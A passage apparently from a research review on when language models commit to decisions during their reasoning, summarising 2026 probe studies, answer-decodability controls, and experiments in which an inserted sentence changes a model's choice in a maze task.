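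*Why2Speak* (2026) used probes to predict from a model's activations whether it would act or abstain. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, the probes did no better than a baseline that used only the text. They scored between 0.64 and 0.68 at that point and 0.976 at the very end, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The paper warns that activations at the end may simply repeat what the model has just written. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), when a model was asked directly for its answer to a calculation, the answer usually became stably correct only near the end of the reasoning, although probes could read intermediate results earlier.

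Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as a decision. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) counts a decision as made when the model's preference among the possible answers becomes stable, whether or not the preferred answer is right. A probe may instead pick up an answer that the model is only about to mention. In a test in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a model was about to name an option that it would later reject. The readout matched that option 79% of the time and the final answer only 30% of the time. One of the test's controls failed, and the paper does not count the result as evidence, but studies of early decisions still need to rule out the possibility that a probe is picking up an upcoming mention.

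Even a strong preference can also change before the model acts. In the maze, the model later changed its preference in 8.9% of the cases where it had given its preferred direction a probability above 0.9. Okcu and colleagues also inserted a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct. This switched the forced choice to that direction in 62.5% of the cases where the model had given its eventual action a probability of at least 0.95. Across all the cases tested, a neutral sentence changed the preference in only 9.6%. The rest of the reasoning usually left the choice unchanged, but a single sentence in it could still have changed what the model did.
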